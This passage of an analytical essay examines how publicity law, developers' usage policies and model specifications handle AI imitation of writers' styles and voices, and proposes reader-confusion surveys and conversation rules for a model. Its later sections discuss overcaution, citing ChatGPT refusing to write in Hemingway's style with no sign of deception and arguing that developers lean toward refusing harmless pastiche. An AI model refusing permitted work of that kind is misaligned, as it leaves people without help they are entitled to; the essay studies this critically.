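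Lawmakers have mostly replied with exceptions. Under the ELVIS Act, uses for news, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody are fair to the extent that the constitutional right to free speech protects them. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill has a similar list and also exempts documentary and biographical portrayals, including partly fictional ones. Both texts withdraw the exception for portraying a real person if the portrayal creates a false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording, though the ELVIS Act does so only if the maker intended that impression. Confusion isn't needed to start a claim, but it can therefore decide whether a film-maker has a defence.

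Courts have also allowed some uses of people's images without their consent. In *Finger v. Omni Publications* (1990), which Angwin cites, a magazine illustrated an article about fertility research with a photograph of a couple and their six children, who had not given permission and had nothing to do with the research. New York's highest court ruled against the family because the subject was newsworthy and the photograph had a real connection to it. Superhuman could try to argue that its tool likewise passed on what notable writers had to say. The comparison seems weak, since Omni's readers were buying an article, while Grammarly's subscribers were paying partly for imitations of the experts.

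California's exception for transformed likenesses offers another way to protect parody. The state's supreme court held in 2001 that an artist could not sell T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, because he had added too little to their faces. By contrast, the court that ruled for Rick Rush's print of Tiger Woods also rejected Woods's publicity claim, because Rush had combined several images into a scene with its own meaning. In the columnist's case, the exception would protect the cat spoof but not a straight-faced imitation. Judges would also have to decide how much creativity is enough, and they don't always agree.

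Ordinary influence needs no exception if the law protects only names, faces and voices, because a young writer who has absorbed the columnist's habits uses none of these. The wider idea of identity in Isbell's suit endangers ordinary influence because it could let a person own a recognisable manner. The plaintiffs answer that a child who learns a guitar riff from a record is nothing like a company that has taken in nearly all the music on the internet and sells access to it by name. This difference is real and suggests limiting the claim to companies that use names to sell imitations. The claim would then not apply to a musician who merely sounds like Isbell.

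The consent view is most persuasive when customers are paying for the name or voice, as with the "Ask" chatbot, and least persuasive when an imitator has copied only a style. Some products will fall in between. A satirist might sell subscriptions to a labelled chatbot of the city's mayor that gives pompous answers to questions about potholes. The chatbot deceives nobody, and the mayor would never agree to it. The satire would probably be fair use under the Tennessee statute, but a court would first have to decide whether subscribers were paying for the satirist's jokes or for the mayor.

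## Turning the confusion test into a rule for a language model

A court judging the labelled chatbot imitating the mayor could examine the product, its notices and its subscribers. A model asked for an imitation has only the conversation to go on and must respond within seconds. Developers have published rules for this situation. Some forbid deception, some require the imitated person's consent, and a few protect particular groups of people.

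### What developers' rules forbid

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the developer can suspend people who break it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the use of someone's likeness, including their voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The ban applies only when both conditions are met. If someone cloned the columnist's voice without asking her, the clone might be acceptable if a clear announcement kept listeners from taking it for her. If she had approved the clone, it wouldn't break this clause even if it fooled everyone, although a separate ban on deceit might cover it. The "could confuse" standard is easier to meet than the trademark test's "likely".

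That clause fits output (D), the recording in a voice like hers, better than prose. For prose, OpenAI bans "impersonation", which it lists with deceit, fraud, scams and spam but doesn't define. Output (C), the column under her byline, would surely break that ban. The openly labelled "Ask" chatbot is harder to classify, because it uses her name but deceives nobody.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from impersonating real people or creating fake personas when the purpose is "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". The rule doesn't apply to "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", and it doesn't mention consent. If no reader thinks of the columnist, trademark law wouldn't cover output (B), the imitation under an invented byline, but the policy still might, since an invented journalist could count as a fake persona.

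The current version of Anthropic's rules took effect on 12 November 2026. According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), the previous version treated automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure that AI was used. Anthropic has dropped that category, so the high-risk rules no longer require either from a news site that publishes a pastiche every morning, labelled or not. The bans on deception still apply to the site.

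Anthropic also bars users from creating content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet, which gives these people and institutions extra protection. The rule covers the mayor as an official. It doesn't cover the columnist herself, but it does cover her newspaper, so a forged column under the paper's masthead would break both this rule and the one on impersonation.

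OpenAI relied on consent for its video generator, Sora. *Creating with Sora safely* says people could record their own appearance and voice, choose who might use them, and withdraw permission later. OpenAI took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not done this. Performers had pressed for such control. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the actor Bryan Cranston had gone to his union, and that OpenAI then promised individuals "the right to determine how and whether they can be simulated". OpenAI was less strict about the dead. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* quotes the company on the "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures if their estates agree. Martin Luther King's daughter Bernice objected, saying "Please stop."

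YouTube, which Google owns, addresses imitation after a video is published. According to Biometric Update, it has a feature that looks for a creator's likeness in uploaded videos and lets the creator request the removal of any made without permission.

| Rule | Depends on deception? | Depends on consent? | Singles out certain people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, likeness and voice | Yes | Yes | No |
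| Anthropic, impersonation | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, elections | Yes | No | Candidates, officials, campaigns, news outlets |
| OpenAI, Sora | No | Yes | Public figures |
| YouTube, removal requests | No | Yes | Creators in its partner programme |
| ChatGPT, refusal of exact style | No | No | Named writers |

### What OpenAI tells the model itself

Usage policies address customers, while OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. Judging by the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers what the model itself knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that writes a column in someone else's name at the user's request isn't lying to the user. Two of the other values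 cover the interests of the column's readers: harm minimisation, which includes the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care for the people affected.

These values don't settle whether to write the column. A new subsection on context tells the model to use conversations and memories to work out what a person wants, but the people at risk from a forgery aren't in the conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A developer that relies on rules could adopt a confusion standard directly, while one that relies on character would have to treat survey results as facts that inform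 the model's judgement.

Some earlier rules were blunter. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which include respecting creators' rights and always using the preset voice. Users can't get a model that speaks only in a preset voice to produce (D), whoever they name. That protects listeners only if the preset voice doesn't sound like a particular real person, as David Greene says NotebookLM's does.

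### What a model can't find out

A court examines one published item, including its byline, label and place of publication, and can order the parties to hand over emails about their motives. A model writes the column before most of those facts exist, and the same request can lead to (A), (B) or (C).

The problem is worse when another company builds its product on the model. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec that the model then cannot know whether there is a separate end user, or how its output relates to what that person sees. The product might put a large label above every column, or it might post the columns straight to a news site.

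The model can ask the user what the column is for. Honest users will usually tell it, which helps, but a forger will say whatever works. The model is better placed when it acts as an agent and publishes the column itself, because it can see the byline field in the news site's form. It can leave the columnist's name out of that field or decline to submit the form.

Another difference makes the confusion test easier to apply to a model. A court's ruling on (C) concerns one user, but a model has to respond to everyone who types the same request, so the developer is choosing a default for people with different plans. A default should be judged by how often it leads to mistakes, which a survey can help to measure. OpenAI's reason for writing defaults in advance was that working everything out from general principles during a conversation is impractical and makes a model's behaviour less predictable.

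Before release, researchers can survey people about samples of the model's imitations, and the developer can use the results to set a default for each kind of request. During a conversation, the model follows those defaults unless the user gives a clear reason to depart from them.

### Running the survey before release

Researchers would start by sorting requests into kinds. For writing, they could separate requests that name a writer, requests that include samples of a private person's writing, and requests that put a real person's name on the result. Speech needs its own categories. So does a model that a customer has fine-tuned on one author's complete works, because such training makes imitations much closer.

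Next, the researchers draw a sample from the writers users ask for, and reserve some places for little-known writers, who would otherwise rarely appear. The model writes several columns in each writer's style, and the researchers keep them all, including the bad ones. They should also run a second version in which someone picks the best of ten columns, since a forger can do the same.

The number of writers matters more than the number of readers. Suppose that net confusion averages 8%, and that it varies between writers with a standard deviation of 6 points because some are much more recognisable than others. The researchers can afford 4,000 readers. They could test ten writers, with 200 readers in the test group and 200 in the control group for each. If 12% of the test group and 4% of the control group name the writer, the 95% margin on the average is

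1.96 × √[ (0.06² + 0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) / 10 ] = 0.041,

or about 4 points. If they test forty writers instead, with 50 readers in each group, the margin falls to about 2.5 points at the same cost.

If the writers' figures follow a bell curve with an average of 8%, about one writer in eight has net confusion above the 15% line, or about five in a sample of forty. With only 50 readers in each group, chance moves a single writer's figure by 5 points or so in either direction, so the researchers would need to retest the writers with the highest figures, using more readers.

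Refusing to imitate a list of those writers could protect them, but it would come close to giving famous writers ownership of their styles. It seems better for a developer to use the test results to decide what the model adds to an imitation, such as a first line identifying it as one, and to apply the same rule to every writer.

The audience should be people who already read the writer, because they are the ones who can be confused. A separate group from the general public would show how far the risk spreads. For products like Grammarly's Expert Review, the researchers would question subscribers instead.

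The main control is the lively column in nobody's style, as in the columnist's survey. A pastiche by a skilled human writer is worth adding as a third version. If readers mistake the human's pastiche for the columnist's work as often as they mistake the model's version, the model is no more deceptive than a kind of imitation the law has long tolerated, though the model can produce far more of it.

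Half of the test columns should carry the model's usual label and half should have no label, since users can delete the label. The true rate of confusion after release will probably lie between the two results.

The developer then needs a threshold. The courts' 15% is a doubtful choice because they adopted it for judging one use at a time. Like a defendant, the developer benefits from a low confusion figure, so it should publish its threshold and questions before collecting any answers. It should treat a kind of request as safe only if the top of the confidence interval falls below the threshold. An average of 8% with a margin of 2.5 points would pass a 15% threshold but fail a 10% one, because the interval reaches 10.5%. A stricter threshold makes more sense for readers who think the columnist wrote the piece than for those who suspect some arrangement with her.

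Each new model needs a new survey, because the old results apply only to the old model's prose. Researchers should include some of the old model's columns in the new survey. If readers mistake those columns for the real writer's work more often than before, the readers have changed. If the rate rises only for the new columns, the new model is a better imitator.

### Could models answer the survey instead of people?

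Recruiting 4,000 readers for every release is slow and expensive. A developer might prefer to prompt a model to answer as a 50-year-old who reads the local paper, then as thousands of other invented people.

Simulating the survey with a model is difficult because confusion depends on what particular readers remember. A respondent names the columnist because she has read the column for years and half remembers how the pieces end. A model's link between that style and that name comes from training text. The model may recognize a nationally famous novelist's style better than most of the public does, and the simulated survey would then overstate confusion. It will understate confusion for the columnist, whose work may barely appear in the training data, and for the school secretary, whose emails wouldn't appear there at all.

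In separate experiments, software was far better than ordinary readers at spotting machine-written poems. A model that recognises machine-written prose from its word choice would be a poor substitute for someone glancing at a news site on a phone. If the model's answer is 6 points from the public's, asking it 10,000 times instead of 200 would narrow the confidence interval without reducing that error.

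A developer can check a simulated panel against people by running both on the same forty writers and seeing whether the panel flags the writers whom human readers confuse most. Suppose that human readers put five writers above 15%, and the panel flags all five. Even a panel that catches only 55% of such writers would flag all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ = 0.05). The developer would need to test several hundred writers before trusting the panel to miss few of those whom readers often confuse, and would have to repeat the check whenever the imitating model or the answering model changed.

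Simulated respondents are still useful before the real survey. They can show that a question is ambiguous, or that a control column reads like a council press release. They could also pick out writers who are likely to score high, so that researchers can test them on people, as long as some writers with low simulated scores are tested on people too. But a simulated panel costs so little that someone could easily try thirty wordings and keep the one with the lowest score, so its results shouldn't count as evidence that an imitation is safe.

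### Rules for the conversation

Once the defaults exist, the model needs only a few cues, all of which appear in the conversation.

| What the user asks for | What the model does |
|---|---|
| A named writer's style, with no other cue | Writes the piece, leaves off any byline and begins with a line calling it an imitation |
| The same, with a real person's byline or a claim to be that person | Asks whether the user is that person, has permission or is writing an obvious spoof, and leaves the name off if there's no good answer |
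| Help in passing the piece off as genuine, or a message in a private person's style that asks for money or passwords | Declines to write the imitation and offers a version in the user's own name |
| A realistic copy of an identifiable person's voice | Produces it only if the product has a record of that person's consent, and otherwise uses a different voice |

OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks instructions by authority, shows how firm each rule could be. In the October 2025 text, nobody could override a root rule, a user could override a user-level default by saying so, and context alone could override a guideline. Mowshowitz reports that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the new version. The opening line could be a guideline, which wouldn't apply when a student is plainly practising. The question about bylines could be a user-level default. The last two rows would be root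 rules, because a user's word shouldn't be enough to override them.

Although this is meant to be a confusion standard, the voice rule depends on consent, partly for practical reasons. Listeners usually match a good clone to its speaker, and a clip can lose its spoken warning when it is shared. Almost any realistic copy of a well-known voice would therefore fail the survey, so asking for a record of consent reaches the same result without running a survey each time.

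### The columnist's four outputs under these rules

The user who wants (A) gets the pastiche, with one extra line at the top that he can ignore or delete.

The user behind (B) gets the same text because he has typed the same request. If he leaves the first line in place, the news site's readers will know that the column is an imitation. If he deletes it, the model can't intervene, and the survey's figure for unlabelled columns estimates how many readers will name the columnist. If he says at the start that he will run the column under an invented byline, the model can suggest keeping the first line, but the columnist's name isn't on the piece and few readers may think of her. Anthropic's ban on fake personas could lead to a refusal here for a separate reason, which is that the writer doesn't exist.

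If a user asks for the columnist's byline, the model asks why. If he says he wants to fool the paper's readers, the model doesn't write the column. If he asks only for her style and adds her name afterwards, the rules have failed to prevent (C).

A product that follows the voice rule won't produce (D). The user can have the column read in another voice, and listeners will judge it as an unfamiliar person's opinion about parking.

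### What each kind of mistake costs

A developer can err by refusing someone who wants a harmless pastiche or by helping a forger. To compare these mistakes, suppose that each published piece has an audience of 1,000, and that refusing would stop one in five deceptive publications because the other users would write the piece themselves or use another model. The numbers here are invented.

| Per 1,000 requests | Published without a label | Share of audience misled | People misled | Mistakes prevented by refusing | Harmless uses lost by refusing |
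|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her style only | 10 | 22% | 2,200 | 440 | 990 |
| Her byline, with no good explanation | 200 | 40% | 80,000 | 16,000 | 800 |
| Her voice, without consent | 100 | 30% | 30,000 | 6,000 | 900 |

On these figures, refusing every request for her style would disappoint 990 people to prevent 440 mistakes, many of them a passing suspicion that she uses a pen name. Refusing the unexplained byline prevents 20 mistakes for each harmless user turned away. The survey supplies only one column of this table, the share of the audience misled. The developer has to use its own records and complaints to estimate how often people publish what they ask for, and that number can matter more. If 50 of the 1,000 style requests ended in unlabelled publication instead of 10, refusing them all would prevent 2,200 mistakes and disappoint 950 people.

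Counting the people fooled also treats all mistakes as equal. A fake email from the school secretary might reach 30 parents and fool 24, far fewer than the figures above, but those parents could lose money. A request for payment in a private person's style therefore gets its own firm rule, regardless of the table's result.

False attribution can do harm even when its audience is small. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank whose website published copied academic work under the wrong names. The campaign seems to have reached few people, so it probably misled few. The scholars whose work it misused still had reason to object, and the false names were meant to make propaganda look respectable.

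A model can usually write the column with a line at the top saying it is an imitation, instead of refusing. This gives the 990 nearly everything they wanted, but it stops fewer forgeries than a refusal would, because anyone can delete the line in a second.

### What the columnist would say against the rule

The columnist's best argument is that the rule restricts only people who are honest about their plans. A forger can ask for a column in her style without mentioning that he intends to pass it off as hers, then delete the first line and add her name. The developer could still truthfully say that its model never wrote a false byline.

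A survey can measure how much the developer contributed to that forgery. Researchers would put her byline on two columns, the model's imitation and a neutral column on the same subject. Suppose 45% of general readers believe she wrote the imitation and 40% believe she wrote the neutral one. Most of the deception would then come from her byline, and refusing to imitate her style would have reduced the share misled by only 5 percentage points. Among her regular readers the gap might be much wider, say 70% against 45%, because people who know her writing would notice that the neutral column doesn't sound like her. If so, her objection is right about the readers she cares about most, and the developer has a reason to be more careful with styles that have a loyal following.

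The rest of the reply depends on what happens after publication, when anyone can see the byline. The columnist could send the forged column to the developer, which could check whether its model wrote the text and for whom. Anthropic now reserves the right to act when it suspects a violation, whereas its previous policy, as Rijo points out, referred to violations it learned of. OpenAI's investigation of the fake think tank began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the website. Such checks come too late for people who have already read the forged column, but they make a second forgery riskier. They also require the developer to keep and search users' conversations, which reduces privacy for everyone who asked for a harmless pastiche.

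### What users would say against it

Users have a different complaint about a rule that treats a real name as a warning sign. Most people who ask a model to write under a real name are using their own, so a model following the rule will question them more often than it questions forgers. The columnist might ask for a first draft in her usual style, and the school secretary might paste in forty of her own emails and ask for the next one. Parodists also need to use real names, since a spoof under the columnist's byline is a familiar kind of joke.

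Developers also have a reason to refuse too much. A forgery can end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, while nobody reports it when a teenager is refused a pastiche to study. ChatGPT refused to write in Hemingway's exact style, with no sign that anyone would have been fooled, which suggests that developers lean toward refusing.

Users can cite the survey to challenge refusals. If a developer's published results show that readers almost never mistake unlabelled imitations of a certain kind for the real thing, the developer can't defend a blanket refusal by pointing to confusion. It would have to rely openly on another reason, such as copyright or consent. The developer should also have people review a random sample of refusals to estimate how many harmless requests were refused.

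When people ask for writing in their own voice, the model should ordinarily accept a single answer confirming who they are. A liar could give the same answer, which is an acceptable risk for a newspaper column but not for an email about a new bank account. Larger customers could prove in advance that they have the right to imitate someone. Anthropic already lets some customers apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a newspaper that wanted to use its own columnist's archive in its drafting tool could go through a similar check.

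The model can write the cat spoof for the parodist, and even put the columnist's name in the title if the joke is obvious. It won't read the spoof aloud in her real voice, so he'll have to find a human impressionist for that.
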